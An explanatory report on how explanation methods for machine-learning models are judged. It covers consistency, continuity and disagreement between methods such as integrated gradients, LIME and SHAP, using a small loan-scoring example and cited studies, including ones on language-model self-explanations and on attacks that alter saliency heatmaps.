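# Criteria for judging explanation methods: consistency, continuity, contrastivity and how to choose among them

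## Explanation methods and the problem of judging them

Many machine-learning models, especially large neural networks, produce an output through more calculations than anyone can follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single image. Explanation methods are procedures for stating, in terms a person can understand, why such a model gave the output it did. The field that develops them is called explainable AI, or XAI.

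In this report, *f* is the model, *x* is an input and *f*(*x*) is the model's output. An explanation method takes the model and the input and returns an explanation, *e*(*f*, *x*). Some methods describe a whole model, but most explain one output at a time.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a very small model. The model rates income at one point per £30,000 a year and payment history at one point per five years without a missed payment. The score is the lower rating, and the bank lends at a score of 1.5 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year and has gone fifteen years without a missed payment gets ratings of 1 and 3, so *f*(*x*) = min(1, 3) = 1, and the bank refuses the loan.

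A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. Most attribution methods need a baseline, an input to compare with; here it can be an applicant with no income and no repayment record, whose score is 0. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the actual input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way:

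$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

On this line the income rating is always the lower of the two, so the score rises only with income. The attribution is 1 for income and 0 for the repayment record. When the input is an image, each pixel gets an attribution, and software displays these numbers as a heatmap.

A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have given another output. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a rejected applicant would have been granted the loan with an income of £45,000. The paper also notes that one refusal may have several counterfactuals, because different changes can lead to approval. An attribution doesn't show which changes would be enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and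 Han, 2020) describes a hypothetical refusal in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would lead to a refusal.

The third kind of explanation is a simple stand-in model that imitates *f* in the neighbourhood of the input. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, runs *f* on each, and fits a simple model *g* to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more. It picks the *g* that minimises

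$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x* (π is the weighting by closeness) and the second how complicated *g* is. A good stand-in for the refused applicant is "score = income ÷ £30,000". It is exact as long as income remains the lower rating. For someone with the same record who earns more than £90,000 it is wrong. When the stand-in is linear, as it usually is with LIME, practitioners read its coefficients as a feature attribution.

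### Why there is no answer key

A bank can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but it has no comparable record of the true reasons for each prediction. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI* that such a record would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted from the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues grant that a printout of every parameter and operation of the network would be a perfectly complete explanation, but no one could use it.

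The easy substitute is to look at some explanations and ask whether they make sense. This was useful in a case described by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A word count showed that the problem was in the classifier, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation alone could not have shown this, because LIME could have produced an equally strange list of words by malfunctioning.

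The opposite mistake, trusting a heatmap because it looks sensible, is more dangerous because nobody looks for a fault. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite a finding that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. A viewer sees the outline of a bird highlighted and concludes that the network recognised the bird by its shape. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a sensible-looking heatmap may mean that the model and the explanation method both work or that both have failed, while an odd-looking one means that one of them has failed but doesn't show which.

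### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods often disagree, which might make the lack of an answer key matter more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreement between them. They meant that the methods put different features at the top, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them expected the raw numbers to differ and did not count that as disagreement. One described a refused loan for which one explanation had a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another had it counting against. This person would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation and distrusted it given the second. But the second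 explanation could just as well be a fault of the method, so it is not a safe reason to distrust the prediction.

To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues defined several scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The team compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top eleven words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a widely used method described below, ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of only 0.001. In a second study, the team showed practitioners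 pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

More recent work also finds that explanation methods disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP, the family to which KernelSHAP belongs, on credit-risk data. When features were ranked over many applicants, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) lists disagreement between methods as an established fact.

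The loan model shows that two sound methods can give different results. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Suppose we start again from the applicant with nothing. If income is added first, the score stays at 0 because the repayment rating is still 0, and adding the rating then raises the score to 1. If the rating is added first, income gets all the credit. On average each feature receives ½, whereas integrated gradients gave 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues worked through the same function at the same input and thought it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

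This model's one-line formula is fully known, yet it does not settle the attribution, so the opacity of large networks can only partly explain why the answer key is missing. The question "how important was income?" is also incomplete, because it does not say whom the applicant is being compared with. If the applicant is compared instead with an accepted borrower whose ratings are both 2, both methods attribute the whole one-point shortfall to income. They would also agree if the score were the sum of the ratings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that all the attribution methods it compares coincide on linear models. *GRANITE* (2026) reports that disagreement comes mainly from features that interact, as in the minimum here, and features that are correlated.

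Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because methods compute different quantities depending on choices such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. This seems right for methods with different definitions. But a method can still be wrong about the quantity it is meant to compute, as KernelSHAP may be when it estimates Shapley values from too small a sample. The conclusion also does not help an applicant who takes the half-and-half split as advice and spends years improving a repayment record that cannot change the decision.

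Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, especially when the methods are closely related. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement across methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, which is reasonable if the methods work on different principles. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a German credit dataset, three variants of SHAP had the same ten top features because they share one way of computing them, while LIME had only six of the ten.

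### Desirable properties in place of a key

Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between unnatural inputs created by the test, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They instead proposed requirements that any attribution should meet. Much of the field has taken a similar approach with looser lists of desirable properties, and Nauta and colleagues collected twelve such properties from the literature. Five of them need to be defined first.

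- Consistency is the demand that the same case get the same explanation, though authors differ on what counts as the same case.
- Continuity, which many papers call stability or robustness, is the demand that similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity is the demand that an explanation tell why this outcome occurred rather than another, or at least that it differ between outcomes.
- Faithfulness, also known as correctness or fidelity, is how truly an explanation reflects what the model does.
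- Plausibility, or coherence, is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or believe.

A researcher can check some of the properties on such a list without knowing the right explanation. To test one form of consistency, for example, the researcher only has to run the method twice on the same applicant and compare the results. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish, because confirming it directly would mean comparing the explanation with the right one, which the researcher doesn't have. When people look at a heatmap and find it convincing, they are judging its plausibility, which can differ greatly from its faithfulness. The explanation that named "Posting" was implausible, but the word count suggests that it was faithful.

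### Three levels of evaluation

A list of properties does not specify how to test for them or whether the tests should involve people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation that most later work has adopted.

In functional evaluation, the researcher computes a score that stands in for quality, without testing explanations on people. The score might be the number of features in an explanation, or how far an attribution moves when the applicant's income changes by a few pounds. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where such experiments would be unethical.

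In a human-grounded test, people, often with no special expertise, do a simplified task using explanations. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations. They might use an explanation and an applicant's details to predict what the model will decide, whether or not that decision is right. Or they might say what would have to change for the bank to lend.

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do their real job. For example, loan officers would process applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would check whether the explanations helped them catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare the explanations against a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of test costs the most but gives the most direct evidence, because it measures whether explanations help users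 do the work they are meant to support.

Researchers have strongly favoured evaluations that take little effort. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers on explanation from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a new method. Of these, 33% offered only examples for the reader to inspect, which cannot show whether a bad explanation comes from the method or the model. Some 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study; a paper could do both. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers (roughly sixteen). In 73 papers, the quantitative evaluation covered only one of the twelve properties, often plausibility.

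The share of papers that offered only examples fell over those years, and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. There has been little sign of change since. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still describes functional evaluation as dominant. He cites a review in which 97% of the papers stated that explanations serve users, while most had not tested their explanations on users.

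## Consistency: the same case should get the same explanation

An applicant who asks the bank twice why it refused the loan should get the same reasons both times. Nauta and colleagues put this as a rule, that identical inputs should have identical explanations, and cite Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, among others, for it. The rule mentions only the input. But an explanation also depends on the model and, for many methods, on random numbers. Nauta and colleagues collect three different demands under the name of consistency:

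- Repeatability: for the same model *f* and input *x*, the method returns the same *e*(*f*, *x*) on every run.
- Implementation invariance: if two models *f* and *g* give equal outputs on every possible input, then *e*(*f*, *x*) = *e*(*g*, *x*).
- Agreement across models: if *f* and *g* have learned the same task, *e*(*f*, *x*) and *e*(*g*, *x*) should be the same or close.

Dembinsky and colleagues define consistency as repeatability alone, and they reject agreement across models outright.

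### Repeatability

Integrated gradients involves no randomness, so repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation. LIME can give different explanations because each run draws different altered copies of the input. The sampling versions of SHAP can too, because the software tries a random sample of feature orders. An exact Shapley value needs every order, and ten features already have about 3.6 million. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order then takes 10,000 calls to the model, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 in total.

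A very small model is enough to see the effect. Take *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, explained at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). If *x*₁ changes first, the product stays at 0, and *x*₂ then gets all the credit for raising it to 1, so the attribution is (0, 1). The opposite order gives (1, 0). The exact Shapley value is the average, (0.5, 0.5). An estimate from a single random order is therefore always wrong, and two such estimates contradict each other half the time. (The loan model behaves in the same way for the refused applicant.)

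With *n* random orders, the estimate for *x*₁ is the share of orders in which *x*₁ came last. Each order contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At *n* = 100 this is 0.05, and about 96% of runs put *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

Unlike their estimated values, the ranking of the two features doesn't settle with more sampling. Their exact values are tied, so each run ranks either one first more or less at random. Two runs of 100 orders each have different top features about 42% of the time, and this figure approaches 50% as the number of orders grows. Measuring repeatability by comparing top features would therefore make extra sampling look useless, even though the estimated values steadily become more repeatable. The values are the better guide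 here, since the unstable ranking only reflects a real tie.

A user can also make a sampling method perfectly repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. Every run then draws the same orders. A method that samples one order would return (0, 1) every time, which is as wrong as before. Fixing the seed helps an auditor reproduce the exact explanation that the bank sent out, but it also hides the variation between runs, which may be the user's only sign of how large the sampling error is.

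It is better to run several seeds and report the spread, or to improve the sampling by pairing each order with its reverse. In this example, a single such pair gives exactly (0.5, 0.5), so the estimate becomes more accurate as well as more repeatable. However, a small spread only rules out sampling noise. If the baseline was a bad choice, the runs will produce similar results, but all of them will be based on the wrong comparison.

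Repeatability is easy to measure, and Dembinsky and colleagues think this may be why so few scores exist for it. Of the 41 groups of scores in their review, two address consistency and 18 directly address faithfulness. Repeatability is also easy to achieve, since even an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would pass every time.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance one of their two basic axioms. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, and that this task does not involve how the network computes that output. Their practical reason is that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at either of two settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. It would be undesirable for the attributions to depend on which setting training reached.

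They show with a pair of tiny networks that some methods break the axiom. Both use the ReLU, a standard building block that replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the inner ReLU. When *x*₁ is at least 1, the order doesn't matter, and when *x*₁ is smaller, both outputs are 0, so *f* and *g* are equal everywhere. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

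DeepLIFT returns (1.5, −0.5) for *f* and (2, −1) for *g*. It compares each unit's value with its baseline value and passes credit backwards in proportion to the changes. In *f*, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the ReLU cuts off the half below zero, so DeepLIFT halves both features' contributions, which were +3 and −1. In *g*, the cut happens earlier, in a unit that only *x*₁ feeds, so only *x*₁'s contribution shrinks and *x*₂'s stays at −1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes credit backwards, treats the two networks differently too.

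Gradients avoid this because of the chain rule: the slope of the output with respect to an input is the same however the calculation is divided into steps. DeepLIFT and LRP instead use differences over finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Methods that only query the model's outputs, such as LIME, satisfy the axiom automatically. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it, along with SmoothGrad, which averages a method's results over noisy copies of the input. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom without giving the same result on every run, or the reverse. KernelSHAP varies from run to run but gives *f* and *g* the same explanation when the random draws are the same, whereas DeepLIFT gives identical results on every run but explains *f* and *g* differently.

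One objection to implementation invariance is that models with equal outputs can compute them differently, and an explanation of how a model works should show the difference. Suppose one bank's program takes the lower of two ratings, and another bank's program looks up the same scores in a stored table. An engineer who has to repair the second program needs to know about the table. The full printout of parameters and operations that Gilpin and colleagues imagined would also violate implementation invariance, even though it would be faithful to the model.

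According to Nauta and colleagues, Montavon replies that the property is still desirable for methods that look inside the model, but that the test must then leave the actual function unchanged. That is a condition for a fair test, and the pair *f* and *g* meets it, but it isn't a reason for the engineer to want the same explanation for both programs.

The objection seems right for explanations of a mechanism but much weaker for attributions, at least as people use them. Users read an LRP heatmap as showing which pixels mattered to the output, so the difference between −0.5 and −1 misleads them about the output. It doesn't help an engineer understand the mechanism either, because nobody could work out from those two scores that one network subtracts early and the other late.

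The axiom also applies only to models whose outputs are equal on all possible inputs, not just on all the available data. Suppose that, in a bank's records, the customers with home insurance are exactly those with a mortgage. Let *x*₁ be 1 for a mortgage and *x*₂ be 1 for insurance. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *g* = *x*₂ then agree on every record, so no test on held-back records will separate them. But for a customer with both, compared with a customer with neither, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (1, 0) for *f* and (0, 1) for *g*.

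Both attributions are correct. A customer who cancels the insurance keeps the score under *f* and loses it under *g*, so a method that gave both models the same attribution would be wrong about at least one of them. Different explanations for two models with identical test results are therefore not evidence against the explanation method. To show that a method violates consistency, a researcher has to know that the models give the same output for every input, either by proof or because someone built them that way.

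### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built a pair of networks for a related test. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a twin for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The twin has the same weights *w*. Only the constants *b* that the first layer adds are different, and they cancel the shift *m*:

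$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after this point is identical, so the two networks give the same output for each digit and have the same accuracy, 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be identical too, and call this requirement input invariance. It differs from implementation invariance because the two networks compute different functions. They give the same outputs only when each receives the digit in its own coding.

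Plain gradients passed the test because the shift doesn't change them. Gradient-times-input, a common variant that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, failed. A background pixel of value 0 gets no attribution from the original network, but in the twin its value is −1, so it gets a nonzero attribution whenever the gradient isn't zero. LRP also failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros but passed with a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the data, because that baseline moves with the shift. When the team added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both baselines and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps. The team also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that would make gradient-times-input produce a heatmap of their choosing.

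In the loan model, shifting an input can reverse the explanation. Suppose the bank recodes income as income minus £30,000 and adjusts the model so that every decision stays the same. The refused applicant, who earns £30,000, now has an income value of 0. Before the change, integrated gradients attributed the whole score of 1 to income and nothing to the repayment record. If the software keeps using zeros as its baseline, it now attributes 0 to income and 1 to the repayment record.

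This happens because the baseline used to represent an applicant with nothing and now represents one who earns £30,000 and has no repayment record. If the bank shifts the baseline along with the data, it gets the old attributions back. The same holds for any constant shift, including the checkerboard, so I think the failures of integrated gradients come from the baseline and not from the rest of the method.

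However, that defence only helps a user who knows about the recoding. Software often prepares the data without the user seeing it, and Kindermans and colleagues note that a bad baseline is harder to spot in sound or text than in a picture. Dembinsky and colleagues class the shift test under faithfulness because the model's behaviour stays the same by design, which makes any change in the explanation unwanted.

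### Agreement across models

When a bank retrains a model, the new model is rarely the same function as the old one. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, whose list of properties Dembinsky and colleagues review, still expect different models trained on the same data to have similar explanations. Atanasova and colleagues, as Nauta and colleagues report, only expect the same explanations when models with the same architecture but different random seeds follow the same reasoning path. Requiring the same reasoning path makes the demand much more reasonable but also harder to test, because the researcher has to compare the models' reasoning without relying on the explanations under test.

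Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, make a fuller case for agreement. If a network recognises pandas by the black patches around their eyes, the explanation for a given panda should point to those patches whether or not that picture was in the training data. An explanation that depends on one training picture has little general support. To measure this, they split the data into several parts and train one network without each part, making sure that the networks are about equally accurate. For each picture, they compare the explanation from the network that never saw it with the explanations from networks that did. Their first score uses the average distance *d* between explanations when both networks classify the picture correctly:

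$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

A score near 1 means the explanations barely change. Fel and colleagues found higher scores for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, than for ordinary networks of similar accuracy. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the explanation method. They intended this, since they wanted to find models that people can trust, but it means a low score isn't necessarily the explanation method's fault.

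Their second score, relative consistency, covers pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. They want the explanations to differ here, arguing that the same explanation for two contradictory predictions would be a logical contradiction. This is doubtful for attributions. If one bank lends to people earning over £30,000 and another to people earning over £40,000, they will disagree about an applicant on £35,000, but "income" is the right explanation of both decisions. Similarly, a heatmap shows which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

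Dembinsky and colleagues object to the whole demand for agreement because equally good models may reason differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and the mortgage and insurance models are a simple example. The demand relies on something close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses this assumption and cites 2025 evidence that models with comparable predictive performance can produce substantially different explanations.

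The objection seems to rule out agreement as a measure of an explanation method's quality. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it gives the same heatmap for every network, while a faithful method would score lower for showing real differences between networks. A 2026 theorem, discussed later, also limits how stable feature rankings can be under retraining.

Agreement is still worth measuring for other reasons. A scientist who uses a model to learn which genes matter in a disease wants a finding that doesn't depend on the random seed. An applicant who spends a year following the bank's explanation also wants it to hold across models, because the bank may use a retrained one for the next application. In both cases, disagreement between explanations is useful information about the models, even if every explanation is faithful.

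### Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model can write out reasons along with its answer. These self-explanations take almost no effort to produce, but they may not be repeatable. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs with the same input. The explanation should change when the answer does, so a fair test of repeatability would compare only runs that ended in the same answer.

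*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such text varies. In its experiment, the model DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, each time in a fresh conversation. The average similarity between two runs was 0.664, on a scale where 1 means no measurable difference. Answers about what data the paper used averaged 0.750, and answers that had to explain something varied more. The explanations were about the paper, not DeepSeek's own outputs, and the measure may score two answers as different when they give the same reason in different words.

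Explanations can also change with the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing, and score how much each field or word contributed to the decision. They used ten datasets and three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, the same instruction with ten worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. The self-explanations were often unstable across prompts. When asked how they had arrived at their scores, different models gave largely inconsistent answers. Some of the instability could be faithful, since a model may actually weigh the fields differently after reading ten examples.

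*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tried to rule this out with a change that should make no difference. During a task, four models could call a tool named "reset_state", which added words to the conversation but did nothing to the task. The models also rated how aversive they found the situation. Between the call and the next step, the average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.66 to 3.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 4.52 to 3.14 for Grok 4 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. Four steps after the call, GPT-5.1 had nearly returned to its earlier level, while Opus 4.5 stayed near 2.6. The paper concludes that all four models failed the test. That follows if the ratings are meant to describe the task. If they describe the model's internal state, the added words might have changed that state, in which case the input was not the same in the relevant sense.

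*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) applies the idea of agreement across models to written reasoning. It tests whether the reasoning that one model writes leads other models to behave in the same way. This avoids part of the Rashomon objection, because the other models don't have to reason alike on their own. But a persuasive explanation could have this effect without being true of the model that wrote it.

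Making the model always pick its most likely next word removes much of the variation between runs. Like fixing the seed in Shapley sampling, this makes the explanation more repeatable but no more accurate. Taking more samples helps less than it does in Shapley sampling, where the average over many orders approaches a value defined by a formula. Self-explanations have no such value to approach, and a model could give the same false reason in a hundred of them.

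## Continuity: similar cases should get similar explanations

Suppose the bank refuses two applicants who are identical except that one earns £10 a year more. Continuity requires that they get nearly the same reasons. We test this by comparing the explanations of an input *x* and a slightly different input *x′*, using the same model both times.

### Two formulas

In the formulas below, *e*(*x*) is short for *e*(*f*, *x*), and ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest result within a small distance *r* of *x*:

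$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The local Lipschitz ratio is a measure of continuity. For categorical data, where tiny changes don't exist, the measure is the largest ratio among pairs of real cases that lie close together.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within the same distance:

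$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x)-e(x')\|$$

If an explanation jumps at some point, the ratio grows without limit for pairs of inputs that lie closer and closer together on either side, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because random sampling estimates it more reliably. Both scores depend on the choice of *r* and of a distance, which a later section covers. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that such distances don't match what people see as a change, and they track the top-ranked features instead.

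As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of 0 on both formulas. Continuity alone therefore cannot show that an explanation is good.

Random sampling can inflate the ratio of explanation change to input change. When two inputs are nearly identical, the ratio divides LIME's sampling noise by a tiny number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of that gap may reflect poor repeatability rather than poor continuity.

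### Why people want it

Users tend to carry an explanation over from one case to the next. A loan officer who learns that income decided one application will expect it to decide similar ones. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation* that someone who wrongly assumes an explanation also covers a similar input may make a bad decision about that input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that people use stand-in models like LIME's to predict what the real model will do nearby, which only works if the stand-in stays roughly the same throughout the neighbourhood.

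Their most striking test used a network that classifies photographs. They searched for a slight change to a picture of a bull mastiff that would make the ratio as large as possible. The altered picture looked the same, and the network's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap was very different.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a way to search for such pictures deliberately. The attack looks for a small change δ to the image that alters the heatmap as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit or changing the predicted label. The program calculates which way to nudge each pixel to alter the heatmap most, takes a small step, and repeats this 300 times. It then keeps the image whose heatmap changed most among those that still have the original label.

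Ghorbani and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. One lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible, and the third concentrated importance in a region the attacker had picked. For comparison, they also nudged every pixel up or down at random. They ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a second collection of small images. The attacks produced very different heatmaps for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

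A doctor might use a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker could move the highlighted region away from the tumour without changing the diagnosis, so the diagnosis would not warn the doctor. The attack requires the network's gradients, which makes it easier for an insider, or someone with a copy of the network, than for an ordinary loan applicant.

### A correct explanation that jumps

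It is tempting to conclude that the explanations in these experiments were wrong. A very small model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose another bank scores applicants by the *higher* of two ratings:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

One applicant has ratings of (1.00, 0.99) and another has (0.99, 1.00). Both score 1.00. The explanation is the gradient, which measures how fast the score responds to a small change in each rating. For the first applicant it is (1, 0), because only *x*₁ affects the score, and for the second it is (0, 1). The ratio for this pair is

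$$\frac{\|(1,0)-(0,1)\|}{\|(1.00,0.99)-(0.99,1.00)\|} = \frac{1.414}{0.01414} = 100$$

The largest ratio near the first applicant is even higher, almost 200, because the gradient flips as soon as *x*₂ exceeds *x*₁, and the nearest point where that happens is only half as far away. For an applicant with ratings of (1.000, 0.999), the largest ratio is almost 2,000. Max-sensitivity is 1.414 in all these cases if *r* is large enough to reach the other side of the boundary *x*₁ = *x*₂, and 0 if it isn't.

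Yet both explanations are right. If the first applicant's *x*₂ rises or falls by 0.005, the score doesn't move, and if *x*₁ changes by 0.005, the score changes by exactly as much. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the success of their attacks with the same geometry. A network with many parameters behaves roughly like a set of flat pieces joined at creases, and a small step across a crease can turn the gradient from horizontal to vertical. (In ReLU networks the pieces really are flat, so the attack has no slope to follow, and the team had to replace the ReLU with a rounded version while searching for δ.)

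The jump still matters when someone applies one applicant's explanation to another, but how much harm it does depends on whether they use the explanation to predict scores or to give advice. A loan officer who used the first applicant's gradient to predict the second applicant's score would get 0.99 instead of 1.00, a tiny error. But telling the second applicant that *x*₁ is what counts would be completely wrong.

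### How much continuity to ask for

The usual objection to continuity is that an explanation should be only as smooth as the model. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A bank's tree might first split applicants by whether they earn at least £30,000, then use debts to assess those who do and payment history to assess those who don't. Even if the bank refuses two applicants who earn £29,999 and £30,001, the first refusal is based on payment history and the second on debts, so a faithful method has to give them different reasons.

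Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) reach the same view about gradients in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. They note that many complaints about gradients changing abruptly come from work on images and text, where researchers make "neighbours" by masking whole pixels or words. Networks can respond abruptly to such changes, and Potyka and colleagues want explanations to show this. They think it is fair to demand robust attributions only when the model itself is robust.

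This seems right about the tree, but a steady output isn't enough to make a gradient explanation continuous. The max model is robust, in that its score never changes by more than the ratings do. Its gradient still jumps where the ratings are equal, because the model's slope changes abruptly there. For a gradient explanation to be continuous, the slope has to change smoothly too.

Shapley values need only a steady score to stay steady themselves, because they add up differences in the score over whole steps from the baseline. Compared with someone whose ratings are both 0, the first applicant's Shapley values are (0.505, 0.495) and the second's are (0.495, 0.505), which gives a ratio of 1. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove for SHAP and two other methods that the more likely the model is to be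 smooth between nearby inputs, the more robust its explanations must be. Integrated gradients with the same baseline still gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) here, like the plain gradient, because each applicant's higher rating stays higher all along the straight line from the baseline.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the objection against their own proposal. They imagined an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different noise mattering in different pictures. They thought the explanation should probably include the noise if it is for an engineer debugging the classifier. But someone who wants to learn about the thing the model predicts needs the stable part, and for that purpose the researchers would even want the explanation to be *more* robust than the model.

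Zhou and colleagues accept that continuity can conflict with correctness, but add that slowly varying explanations are easier for users to understand than erratic ones, whether or not they are correct. Their experiments show how hard it is to generalise from explanations that vary a lot. They used SHAP to explain a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In one review the word "memorable" got an attribution of 0.48, so a reader might expect more strongly positive words to get at least 0.48. That held for only 3.1% of such words. To be right about 90% of the time, the reader would have to predict a range from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be much use.

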